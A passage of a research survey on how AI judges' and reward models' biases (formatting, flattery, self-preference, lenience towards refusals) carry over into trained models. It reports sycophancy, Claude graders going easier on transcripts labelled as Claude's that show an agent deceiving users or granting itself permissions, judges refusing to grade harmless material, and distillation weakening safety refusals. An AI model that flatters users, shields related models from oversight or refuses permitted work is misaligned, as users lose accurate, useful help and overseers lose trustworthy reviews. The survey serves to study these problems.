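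This is roughly what the odds formula predicts for repeated rounds, although the experiment didn't test the formula. The team's main DPO runs also used a weaker penalty than the worked example, 0.1 instead of 0.25. With that penalty and the same bonus of 0.5, the formula predicts that hedging would rise from 10% to 94% in a single round.

### From labels to a reward model to a trained model

Zhang and colleagues also measured how few labels it takes to create a bias. They started from UltraFeedback and removed the pairs that contained the formatting they were studying. A reward model trained on the rest scored the version with a list higher in 51% of test pairs, about chance. Then they added pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had a list. When these made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model scored the version with a list higher 77.5%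 of the time. Even at 0.14%, the figure was 71.5%.

Reward models with a stronger preference for bold text produced trained models that used more of it. Even the reward model built from the cleaned data led the trained model to use more formatting, perhaps because that reward model still mildly preferred bold text (57.5%).

This experiment is rare in covering all three stages, from labels to reward model to changed model. But the researchers planted the bias using pairs that differed in nothing else, which made it unusually easy to learn. In ordinary data, responses with lists tend to differ in other ways too, so it may take many more examples for a judge's taste to carry over to the model.

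When two responses differed only in formatting, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 87%. These preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 scored four separate qualities there instead of giving one overall preference. If so, a judge's instructions can reduce how much its taste affects the labels.

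In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for biases that nobody had planted, involving length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took answers to 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite it back, so that GPT-4o had written both versions. Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority view with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data.

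The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with about 50% for random guessing. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was above 50%. The models very strongly preferred lists, but people liked them too, so the rate for list structure was only about 15%. A strong preference is evidence of a bad judge only if the people it stands in for don't share it. The researchers built the pairs to isolate likely biases, so 39.4% is not an estimate of how often reward models are wrong in general.

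The training data provides part of the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used lists, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, which is barely a preference. Yet on the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models had apparently learned much stronger rules from weak patterns in the labels. The study did not include training a chatbot on any of these scores.

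Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial models as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. Shapira and colleagues trace flattery to bias in human labels, and they see their analysis as support for AI feedback, which could avoid the annotators' biases. But with the AI judges of 2025, switching from human to AI labels might have made flattery worse.

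Shapira and colleagues showed that a bias in a reward model predicts which way a chatbot's behaviour will shift. They gave public reward models factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, along with 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less common where it scored correction higher. This selection didn't change the chatbot's weights, but a version of the chatbot trained with PPO also agreed with false claims more often than the version before that training.

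### A bias that needs no judge

DPO can train a model toward preferences that no judge held. Part of Olmo 3's data comes from a fixed rule that always prefers the larger model's answer. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026), Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues tested this rule on a wider range of models and got much worse results than Geng and colleagues had. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks from its original preference data, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. When the team replaced those answers with ones from a single pair of models, it lost an average of 0.1 points instead.

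They start from the fact that two models nearly always differ in style. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who saw only the bullet points could identify the "better" answer 70% of the time, by the formula ½ + ½ × |0.7 − 0.3|. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so collecting more of them doesn't lower that figure.

Real pairs of models differed by about this much or more. In one case, the larger Qwen3 model gave the longer answer in 82% of pairs, while in the judged data the preferred answer was longer in 55%. On maths problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting could perfectly separate the preferred and rejected answers from one pair of models. Models trained on these pairs learned to tell preferred answers from rejected ones much more accurately than models trained on the judged data, but their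 benchmark scores didn't improve to match. They had probably learned to recognise the larger model's style. The team didn't test this by altering the style features, so the causal link is still an inference.

The bias in this study came from the models that wrote the answers, but a judge's taste can enter the same way. DPO picks up any feature that predicts the label, whether the link comes from which model wrote the answer or from the judge's taste.

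Drawing answers from more models helps with only one of these problems. When Curci and colleagues used answers from nine models without a judge, average scores improved for three of the four models they trained, though not to the level reached with judged data. Their proof that a varied pool can remove the bias assumes that winners are chosen only for quality. A judge that prefers lists violates that assumption. It would favour lists whichever model wrote them, so adding more models wouldn't help.

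### Do the gains come only from a stronger judge?

In 2023, developers of open models often trained them first on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then on verdicts from GPT-4. The second step greatly improved the models, and many people credited this to learning from feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the improvements came from switching to a better model for the second step.

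They tested this by having models imitate GPT-4's answers from the start. For most models, imitating GPT-3.5 and then training on GPT-4's verdicts raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But imitating GPT-4 alone did as well or better for every model. Once a model had learned from GPT-4's answers, GPT-4's verdicts added little or nothing, and the pattern was similar with Claude. The test favored feedback, because the model that gave the verdicts also graded the results.

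A judge can only choose among the answers the student produces. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this limit with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. With verdicts on 500,000 pairs of its own answers, the student improves but stays well below the teacher, because it almost never produces a top answer for the judge to reward. By the same reasoning, a developer who trains a model on a rival model's answers should expect to import more of the rival's habits than one who uses only its verdicts.

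However, how much a model gained depended more on the model itself than on whose answers the judge had compared. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on judged answers from the stronger Mistral 7B, its win rate was 47.6%, compared with 45.0% when they used its own answers. Mistral still reached 68.5% when they trained it on Llama's.

Later work suggests that a judge doesn't have to be stronger than the model it trains. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) used a model with 125 million parameters to label preferences for models of up to 13 billion. The results were about as good as with human labels, and sometimes better, and the size of the labelling model made little difference. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that written critiques from a weaker model raised a stronger one's score from 71.67% to 75% on two years of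 a maths competition. That gain is only two problems out of 60, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Unlike a bare verdict, a written critique can also point out a missing constraint or suggest a better approach.

Verdicts alone can train a student very effectively when the judge is good at the task. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked a judge whether a student's mathematical reasoning was correct and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. With a strong judge, this worked about as well as checking against the true answers, and better once they had enough unlabelled problems. Combining the judge with true answers added 5 to 10 points for models with under a billion parameters, but only about 1.5 points for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model's smaller gain fits Sharma and colleagues' view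 that a judge helps most when it is much more capable than the student, although model size could matter for other reasons.

All of these studies measured how capable the trained models became, but none checked whether the models had picked up the judge's tastes. One can happen without the other, because the odds formula has no term for the judge's ability. A judge too weak to improve a model's maths could still change how often the model hedges.

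## Do judges favour answers that sound like their own?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own or its family's answers higher than they deserve. In benchmarks, this makes a lab's models look better than they are. In training, a rival judge mostly scores answers that the trained model wrote, so self-preference would have little effect if the judge favoured its own answers only because it knew it had written them. But if the judge favours answers written in a style like its own, the trained model will score too high whenever it writes that way.

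### Measuring self-preference

The usual measure is a subtraction:

self-preference = judge's win rate for its own answers − win rate a reference gives those answers

The reference for measuring self-preference can be human raters, a panel of other models or an automatic check, such as running the code. If a judge picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons and human raters pick it in 60%, its self-preference is 10 percentage points. Without a reference, a high win rate might only mean that the judge writes good answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) applies the same correction to scores instead of wins.

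Zheng and colleagues compared AI judges with people in their 2023 MT-Bench work. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and an early Claude gave itself one 25% higher. But these judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The team concluded that it had too little data to tell whether judges favour their own answers. They also could not easily run a controlled test, because rewriting one model's answer in another's style is hard to do without making it better or worse.

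### Recognition or familiarity?

An early explanation was that judges recognise their own work. Using summaries of 2,000 news articles, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that the better a model could pick out its own text, the more it favoured that text. To test whether recognition caused the preference, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model to make each better or worse at recognising its own summaries, and measured how its self-preference changed.

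Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered another explanation in 2024, which was familiarity. They measured it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A text's perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a one-in-two chance, and 10 if it gives every token a one-in-ten chance. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it builds them from tokens it rates as likely. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* that Wataoka's team found judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did. If familiarity is the cause, a judge would favour answers it found predictable regardless of who wrote them.

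Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that self-preference was more closely related to recognition and answer length than to perplexity, so familiarity is probably not the whole explanation. Recognition and familiarity also overlap, since a model may recognise its own text by the same habits that make the text predictable.

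### What newer models do

Ansari and colleagues tested much more recent judges on 620 medical questions from practising American doctors. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered every question. Each of the eight then ranked all eight answers, in random order and with no names attached. For each answer, the team took the average place given by the other seven judges and subtracted the place given by the model that wrote it. Every judge ranked the same answer, so differences in quality between answers cancel out.

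All eight judges favoured their own answers. On average they placed them 1.22 places closer to the top than the other judges did.

| Judge | Average place of its answers, all judges | Places it moved its own answers up | Share of competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
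| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column is misleading on its own. The Qwen models seldom ranked their own answers above the competition, but they still placed them higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 could hardly have moved its own answers up by more than one place, because the other judges already put them in about second, so its figure isn't evidence that it is less biased than the GPT judges.

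The bias was about the same when the judges ranked answers without a rubric (1.26 places), and about half as large in simulated consultations with patients. Ansari and colleagues measured it throughout against other AI judges and had not finished their review by physicians, so a judge that ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do may occasionally be right.

Pombal and colleagues checked judges against a more objective reference, the results of running code. They took programming problems and turned each test of the code into a yes-or-no criterion. On tests that the code had failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own code by mistake as to pass code from unrelated models. The ratio was still about 14 among the solutions that judges in general found hardest to assess. These errors were rare, and GPT-5 got 97% of all its verdicts right. GPT-5 may have repeated the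 misunderstanding that caused the bug, which would have little to do with preferring its own style of writing.

On HealthBench's medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, measured against a majority vote of five other models. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than those about accuracy. Pombal and colleagues also found the bias much stronger when a judge compared two answers directly than when it checked one answer against criteria. Developers often use direct comparison to collect preference pairs.

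Other results are more mixed. *UDA* (2025) reports that judges ranged from underrating their own answers by 38% to overrating them by 90%, relative to other judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models on judging text about images and found some self-preference in all of them, but relatively little in GPT-4o. In *The Quiet Bundling*, a test of coding agents, neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.3 rated code from its own company more favourably. A developer therefore has to measure self-preference for the specific judge and task.

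### Are their own answers simply better?

The main objection to the early findings was that strong models prefer their own answers because those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents.

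The objection that models prefer their own answers because those answers are often better was mostly right. Models that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate judges, and they preferred their own answers more often. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths answer and only one of the two answers was correct, it had chosen the correct one about 97% of the time.

A judge's preference for its own answers is more worrying when those answers are wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it chose its own answer in 86% of the maths comparisons and 73% of the factual ones. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often. Chen and colleagues found that judges did this less when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict.

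Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even these exceptions mostly aren't self-preference. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. To separate the two, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model and asked it to judge again:

bias towards itself = support for its own wrong answer − support for another model's wrong answer

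In this version of the maths test, the judge compares each wrong answer, whether its own or another model's, with the same correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% of being better than the correct one, and other models' wrong answers about 34%. The remaining bias was therefore 20 points, but this estimate is based on only 20 problems.

Most judges showed much less self-preference after the correction. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported remained. GPT-4's preference for its own news summaries, one of the best-known early results, reversed: it supported its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, which is not ideal because it is related to GPT-4. The benefit of written reasoning also became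 inconsistent, and some Qwen judges favoured their own answers more when they reasoned first.

More of the bias remained on open-ended tasks, about a fifth of it for following instructions and a third for truthfulness. The correction could also hide a judge's preference for its own model family if models from that family wrote some of the substitute answers. The part of the bias that Roytburg and colleagues remove is still harmful in training, because a judge that approves wrong answers from every model will also approve them from the model being trained.

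### How much is left when people set the standard?

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to control for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained people rated every answer on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness, and the same nine models rated them too. The team then fitted an equation of roughly this form:

judge's score = baseline + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a relative wrote it)

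The baseline accounts for a judge that scores every model generously, and β measures how closely its scores follow people's. After accounting for both, γ is the extra credit the judge gives its own answers, and λ is the extra credit it gives its family's. For example, with a baseline of zero, β at 0.8 and γ at 0.25, a judge would give 0.40 to another model's answer that people had rated 0.5, and 0.65 to its own answer with the same rating.

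The real effects were far smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers by roughly 0.02, on a scale where most scores lay between 0.90 and 1. That was still about as large as the gap between the two models, so it could determine which ranked first. Older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and the small Llama 3 model graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models.

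Controlling for length barely changed these estimates. Noise in the human ratings is a bigger concern. When the ratings miss real differences in quality, those differences can show up as favouritism in the equation, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that this could inflate their results. They got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with scores from models outside the judge's family, so noise is less likely to explain the whole effect.

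### Judges and their relatives

In the same study, the GPT and Claude judges also gave extra credit to other models from their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, raised the scores of two older Claude models. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no such pattern.

Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't show how much judges favour other models in their family. But if judges had favoured only their own answers, the average would have been about 0.6, so they probably favoured their relatives' answers almost as much as their own.

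The evidence from Pombal and colleagues is less clear. On HealthBench, the two larger Gemma judges overrated the smallest Gemma model by 3 to 4 points, but two of the three Qwen judges overrated it by at least as much, so the Gemma judges may not have been favouring their own family. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, both from OpenAI, marked each other down slightly, so judges evidently don't always favour models from their own developer.

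A judge's preference for its own model family matters most when it chooses between answers from many models, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. If answers from that family win slightly too often, DPO trains the new model to imitate them more. A related problem, preference leakage, arises when the judge later grades a model trained on such data.

### Does it matter whether the judge knows who wrote the answer?

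Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of their questions with every answer labelled with its model's name. The bias shrank slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, although it should have grown if loyalty to a name were the cause. The judges were mostly responding to something in the answers, such as style, formatting or ideas about what a good answer contains.

In the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether its models grade a record differently when told that Claude produced it. Anthropic relies on Claude models to review records of other Claude models' behaviour, so a lenient grader could conceal a safety problem. The graders read invented records of an AI agent at work, some of which showed the agent misleading a user or giving itself extra permissions. The prompt attributed each record either to Claude or to another company's model, but a small Claude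 model that was not among the graders had written all of them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when it was told that Claude had written the record, especially if the prompt also reminded it that it was Claude. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured the Claude label by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was under 0.1 and not statistically significant.

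These results are reassuring about the label. But the records were the same whichever name the prompt gave, so the test could not detect leniency towards Claude's way of writing or acting. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique posted on the forum LessWrong, raises a broader concern about a later report, whose graders came largely from the Claude family. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions.

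A label usually plays no part in training either, since the rival judge receives only the text. The kind of preference that Ansari and colleagues found with names hidden could therefore affect a trained model.

### Reward models have favourite styles too

A reward model can favour a particular model's style even if it has never written an answer itself. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on 4,800 answers to realistic user prompts. They used ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to measure how predictable each answer was.

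Raw predictability would not have been enough, because every model finds a bland sentence easy to predict. The team therefore calculated how much more predictable an answer was for one model than for the rest:

closeness to a model's style = its log probability for the answer, per byte − the median of that figure for the other models

All five reward models' scores had weak but statistically significant correlations with this measure. The average strength was about 0.1, or about 1% of the variation in how the reward model ranked answers. For particular styles, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variation. A reward model can therefore penalise one company's style as well as reward another's.

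Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn these preferences from preference data that particular models wrote or labelled, but their results don't show this. Some of the correlation could also reflect quality, if better answers are more predictable for some models than for others. The team thinks it plausible that reward models are also sensitive to the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but couldn't check because those companies don't provide the token probabilities the test requires.

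### How the trained model could pick up the rival's phrasing

The formula for reinforcement learning shows what such a taste would do. Suppose a judge's score is the answer's quality, q, plus a bonus for predictability:

r = q + c × log(p)

Here p is the probability that the rival model would have written the same answer, and c is the strength of the taste. With b again as the weight of the drift penalty, the result of training is:

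new probability ∝ old probability × exp(q/b) × p^(c/b)

The trained model's probabilities are now partly a copy of the rival's, even though the developer didn't train it on any text the rival wrote. Suppose that before training, the model opens half its answers with "Great question!" and the answers are otherwise equal. If the rival is four times as likely to write the version with the compliment, and c is half of b, the odds double and the compliment appears in two-thirds of answers. If c equals b, it appears in 80%.

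This resembles a weak form of on-policy distillation, although some of the effect would be to favour generally predictable prose rather than the rival's particular style. A real judge's preferences may not follow this formula, since predictability seems to explain only part of self-preference.

The studies above found biased verdicts and biased reward models, but none of them trained a chatbot on those scores to see whether its phrasing moved towards the rival's. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning went better when the reward model and the trained model shared a base model. They suggest that a shared style may be part of the reason, but better performance doesn't show that the phrasing changed. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make models exploit their judges' weaknesses sooner, but leave that for future work.

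A direct test would be to train copies of one model with judges from different companies, then measure which judge's writing each copy comes to resemble. Researchers could do this now with downloadable judges such as Qwen and Gemma, and they could see the probabilities these judges assign to any text.

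## Do refusals carry over from the judge?

A judge's preferences about refusals affect whether a model answers at all, not just how it words its answer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all train their models to decline some requests, so those models, as judges, might give other models higher scores for declining too. The main study of this, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), compared AI judges with ordinary chatbot users.

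### AI judges are kinder to refusals than users are

Pasch used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Pasch kept only conversations with a single prompt, which left 49,938 pairs of answers. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs.

To find the refusals, Pasch trained a small classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled answers, and it was 88% accurate. It separated ethical refusals, where the model declines because a request might be harmful or improper, from technical ones, where the model lacks some ability, such as access to today's news. It put answers that only added a disclaimer in separate categories. About 2,700 of the roughly 100,000 answers were ethical refusals.

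| Type of answer | Users (won / lost / tied) | GPT-4o (won / lost / tied) | Llama 3 70B (won / lost / tied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% / 33% / 31% | 46% / 44% / 9% | 50% / 47% / 3% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% / 51% / 41% | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 58% / 15% |
| Technical refusal | 16% / 46% / 39% | 27% / 59% / 14% | 24% / 66% / 9% |

Ethical refusals lost about half the time with both users and GPT-4o. In the other half, users mostly declared a tie, while GPT-4o picked the refusal more often than users did. GPT-4o declared fewer ties for every type of answer, which explains only part of the gap. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won 14% of comparisons judged by users, 32% of those judged by Llama and 38% of those judged by GPT-4o.

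Pasch also controlled for the answer's length, its similarity to the prompt and the same features of the competing answer. With these controls, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. Both judges therefore penalised ethical refusals less than users did, but not technical ones. Pasch calls this moderation bias.

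Pasch's explanation is that developers train their models to value caution, and the models then reward it in others. That is plausible, but the study did not test it and covered only two judges, both released in spring 2024. No one appears to have repeated the comparison with the judges developers use now.

The nearest independent check is *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which asked 480 Americans to imagine a harmless or malicious reason for a request and then rate a chatbot's reply. People liked full answers best, followed by "partial compliance", which gives general information without usable detail. Partial compliance provoked less than half as much negative feeling as a flat refusal.

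The team then had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same kinds of replies. These scorers often ranked partial compliance below the other ways of not fully answering, and several ranked flat refusals first when the prompt stated a malicious motive. But two of the reward models ranked full answers first when requests looked harmful, whatever the motive. The study confirms that automatic scorers and users disagree about refusals, but not that all scorers lean towards refusing.

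### Overcautious judges or impatient users?

Pasch doesn't say whether the users or the judges are right. One reading is that the judges are overcautious. A user who asks a reasonable question and gets a lecture votes against it, while the judge gives it credit for being responsible. In that case, a developer who trained on the judges' verdicts would get a less useful chatbot.

The other reading is that users undervalue proper refusals. Someone who wants help harassing a neighbour will not vote for the model that declines, and the neighbour doesn't get to vote. Zheng, Hu and colleagues found some support for this, as their participants preferred full answers even when imagining a malicious motive. However, the participants were only playing a role, and the team couldn't check how well they kept to it.

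Pasch's averages can't show whether the judges' extra leniency toward refusals is justified, because they combine prompts a model should refuse with prompts it should answer. A better test would have people first mark which prompts a model should refuse, then compare the judges' leniency on the two groups. If the judges are more lenient mostly when a model refuses dangerous requests, a developer might reasonably prefer the judge's ratings to the users'.

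### How much difference could it make?

The odds formula gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. When users judged, the ratio of wins to losses was 1.09 for normal answers and 0.16 for ethical refusals, or 0.15 times as high for refusals. When GPT-4o judged, the ratios were 1.05 and 0.62, or 0.59 times as high for refusals. Since 0.59 is about four times 0.15, a model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts would have about four times the odds of refusing as a copy trained on users' votes, if b, the weight of the drift penalty, is 1. If the copy refused 2% of prompts, the model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts would refuse about 7.6%.

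This is only a calculation, since Pasch didn't train a model. It ignores ties, and it assumes that training runs to completion and that Chatbot Arena's mixed pairs resemble a choice between refusing and answering the same prompt. It also applies one average preference to every prompt, which is the least realistic assumption. A real judge may favour refusals of dangerous requests and penalise refusals of harmless ones, which would push the trained model to refuse more dangerous requests and fewer harmless ones.

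By the same arithmetic, moderation bias needn't make a model refuse more than before, because both GPT-4o and the users preferred normal answers to refusals on average. A model that refused 10% of prompts before training would end up refusing about 1.6% with users' votes and 6.2% with GPT-4o's verdicts. With b = 0.25, those figures would fall to less than 0.01% and about 1.3%. GPT-4o's leniency toward refusals would preserve some that training on users' votes would have removed.

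### From labels to behaviour

Training a model on labels that favour refusals doesn't always teach it to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to teach small Brazilian Portuguese models to refuse harmful requests through DPO. In one attempt, each pair contained a good refusal and a harmful answer that the model itself had written. The model learned to tell the two apart almost perfectly, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Another attempt used about 28,000 ready-made pairs.

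They attribute this to DPO comparing two finished answers, while a model's behaviour depends heavily on the first word it chooses. If the model nearly always starts by complying, a small set of pairs may not change that. None of these labels tested a rival judge's taste, but they show that a model can fail to learn even a strong and consistent preference for refusing from its training data.

Imitation worked much better. After training directly on written refusals mixed with ordinary examples, the model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. An earlier version trained with too few ordinary examples refused half of a small set of harmless prompts.

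Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to withhold answers, as in Yue and Vance's trivia experiments. But their judges checked accuracy. No published experiment seems to have trained copies of one chatbot with judges from different companies and compared how often the copies refuse.

The judge's instructions may matter more than its own tendencies. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a setup in which OpenAI's GPT-5 mini checked whether the model being trained had refused a harmless prompt, and that model earned a higher reward if it hadn't. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to discourage refusals, regardless of how it might rate them in an open comparison.

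The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes using Claude Sonnet 4 to spot refusals in tests of Hermes 4, an open model that refuses unusually little. On the report's scale, where higher scores mostly mean fewer refusals, Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode and Sonnet 4 scored 17. A cautious judge can evidently help a developer build a much less cautious model. Deciding whether an answer is a refusal leaves less room for taste than deciding which answer is better.

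Even so, AI judges and people can disagree about how heavily a reply is moderated. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 100 sensitive statements from ChatGPT and Gemini, through both their websites and their developer interfaces. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and human annotators then judged which version of each reply was more heavily moderated. The models agreed with the annotators in only 14% to 49% of cases. The annotators were two of the researchers, so their judgments aren't an independent standard either.

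### Judges that decline to judge

Lipphardt and colleagues had also wanted to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, but its developer interface blocked every request to judge moderation, with safety given as the reason, so they used only judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer building a preference dataset could face the same problem, and if they switched judges, a different company's model would label the most sensitive material.

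Judges can also refuse to grade inoffensive material. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, asked 25 judges which of two passages about COVID-19 better answered a query. Claude Sonnet declined to give 24.7% of its verdicts and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, while the other judges, including Claude Haiku, declined none. The researchers also warn that rewording the instructions can change whether a judge answers.

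When a judge refuses to score an answer, the missing score is easy to overlook. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score their model and found that it refused to score two of six safety questions, whatever the answer was. Anthropic's interface returns such a refusal as a normal, successful response, so the software averaged the other four questions without reporting an error. The same gap had affected eight of the project's earlier reports.

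In training, the effect of a refusal depends on what triggers it. If the judge declines because of the prompt, as it did with the two safety questions, the developer gets no comparisons for that prompt, and the trained model falls back on its old behaviour or on what it learned from other prompts. The missing prompts are unlikely to be random. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to rewrite hate speech in cleaner language generally refused more often when the passage was more toxic. Judging is a different task, but a judge may well react to the same passages in the same way.

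If the judge declines to grade some pairs because of what an answer says, the remaining labels can reverse its overall preference. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with a frank answer and a refusal, and the judge would prefer the frank answer in 600 of them. A safety filter then blocks the 300 pairs with the most detailed frank answers, all of which the judge would have preferred. Of the 700 remaining pairs, the refusal wins 400, or 57%. DPO on those labels would encourage refusing, even though the judge would have preferred the frank answer in most of the original pairs.

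Scoring can cause a similar problem. If a developer's software records a missing score as zero, a frank answer that the filter blocks gets the lowest possible reward, while a refusal to the same prompt gets an ordinary score. The model then learns to avoid whatever the filter blocks. Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid this by recording refusals separately from unreadable answers. They also calculate how much the missing verdicts could change their results in the worst case.

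A judge's failure to grade an answer can also look like a real verdict. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of how models respond to biology research prompts, one judge, Writer's Palmyra X5, labelled 58.1% of answers "non-responsive". Two other judges gave that label to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same answers. The researchers found that the affected answers contained long technical text, so the judge had failed, not the models. A developer who used those labels to filter training data would have discarded many detailed biology answers.

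### Do safeguards survive distillation?

Moderation bias raises the worry that a rival's model passes on too much caution. Anthropic, however, worries about too little. Anthropic's February post called illicitly distilled models "unlikely to retain" safeguards, such as those against helping people develop bioweapons. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, makes the milder claim that distillation copies capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards". That could be true even if some safeguards carry over. The February post doesn't report a test of its claim, but other researchers have run relevant experiments, mostly by training students on a teacher's answers rather than its verdicts.

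The most direct test across companies is in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026). They gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, in ten languages, and trained three models from other companies on its replies. After training, all three gave unsafe answers to more of the 3,150 test prompts than before.

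| Model | Unsafe answers before training | Unsafe answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The teacher itself gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of prompts. When the team repeated the training, the rise for Llama was within the range of chance, but the other two rises were not.

The subtlety of the teacher's replies was probably part of the problem. About a third of o1-mini's replies carefully tried to be useful without causing harm, rather than plainly refusing. When the researchers removed these borderline replies, the damage shrank, and two of the three models ended up safer than they had started. The students had apparently learned to discuss dangerous subjects as o1-mini did, but not where to stop. The new training may also have weakened the safeguards they started with.

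Training on harmless material can also weaken refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that after distillation on ordinary tasks, student models from several families were better at following instructions but also more willing to help with harmful requests. This is closer to Anthropic's accusation that the Chinese labs collected mainly coding, reasoning and tool-use material.

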